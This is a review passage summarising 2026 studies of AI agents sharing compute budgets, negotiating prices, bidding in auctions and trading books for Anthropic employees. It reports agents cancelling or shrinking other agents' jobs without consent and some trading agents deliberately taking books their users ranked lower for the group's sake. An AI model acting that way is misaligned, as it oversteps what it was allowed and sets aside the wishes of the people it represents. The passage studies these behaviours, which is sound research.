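*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents working for different researchers, whose computing jobs shared a budget too small to run them all. Any agent could start jobs and shrink or cancel other agents' jobs. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline.

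Teams also used the budget badly. With Claude Opus 5, they completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while a single agent serving all the researchers reached 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per game. But games with such interference usually produced more value than games without it, so fighting over the budget can't be the main reason for the losses. The losses more likely occurred because no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

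The effect of adding a team lead to the Claude teams supports this explanation. The lead was an extra agent with no jobs of its own and, unlike the agenda setters in the legislative models, no share to claim. It improved results at every team size, even when it could only give advice. When it also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but teams of 16 did not.

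A lead did not help with every problem. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request. Someone had almost always sent that request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. When the researchers reran failed games with Claude Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 46% of them with no changes, in 47% when only a lead could place the order, and in 73% when the order was blocked until the agent placing it had read its messages.

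### Buying and selling

In a market, an agent that can't agree with one partner may be able to find another. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents cope well with this choice. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in which agents negotiate the price and other terms of products such as phones and apartment rentals. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, while others have several buyers, several sellers, or both.

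Across five models, the average score fell from 36.4 out of 100 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. Two open models lost 7.7 and 11.5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.7. Agents agreed quickly on mediocre terms, and no model timed out in more than 8.2% of its negotiations. Depending on the model, the average deal captured between 57% and 67% of what the two sides could have gained together.

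The fall in scores may exaggerate how badly the agents handle competition, because the scoring formula rewards equal division. A buyer and seller who achieve the full possible gain in the first round score 100 if they split it equally but 49 if they split it 90 to 10. Competition should often produce unequal splits, since a second buyer can drive up the price. In larger markets, the benchmark also compares each deal with the best one that any buyer and seller could have made, so a reasonable deal between a less well-matched pair gets a lower score.

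An auction experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of agents losing trades by demanding too much. Three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades halfway between its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is lower.

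The researchers compared auctions where agents knew only how the buyers' valuations and the sellers' costs ranked with auctions where they knew the exact amounts. Exact information reduced the total gains, as a share of the maximum, for several of the ten models:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

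For example, suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask for 50, so they trade at 60. If both know the figures, the buyer may bid 45 and the seller may ask for 75, each trying to take most of the gain. They don't trade, and the gain of 40 is lost.

In much of bargaining theory, private information is the obstacle to agreement, but here revealing it made agreement harder. The one-shot format probably worsened the problem, because the agents couldn't revise their prices after seeing that they had asked for too much.

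Anthropic has also let agents trade real goods on behalf of its employees. In *Project Deal*, the software gave agents turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, much as the next proposer is drawn at random in a legislative model. Erdogan and colleagues report that about 70 people took part for a week in December 2025 and that their agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

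In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each participant had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded on their behalf. The agents' rankings of the books matched the participants' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. This problem differs from holding out or failing to coordinate, and better bargaining alone wouldn't solve it.

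When Anthropic reran the market with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone could get one. Bargaining models usually assume that each party pursues its own payoff. An agent that gives way for the sake of the group doesn't fit that assumption, and its user may not have wanted it to be so generous.
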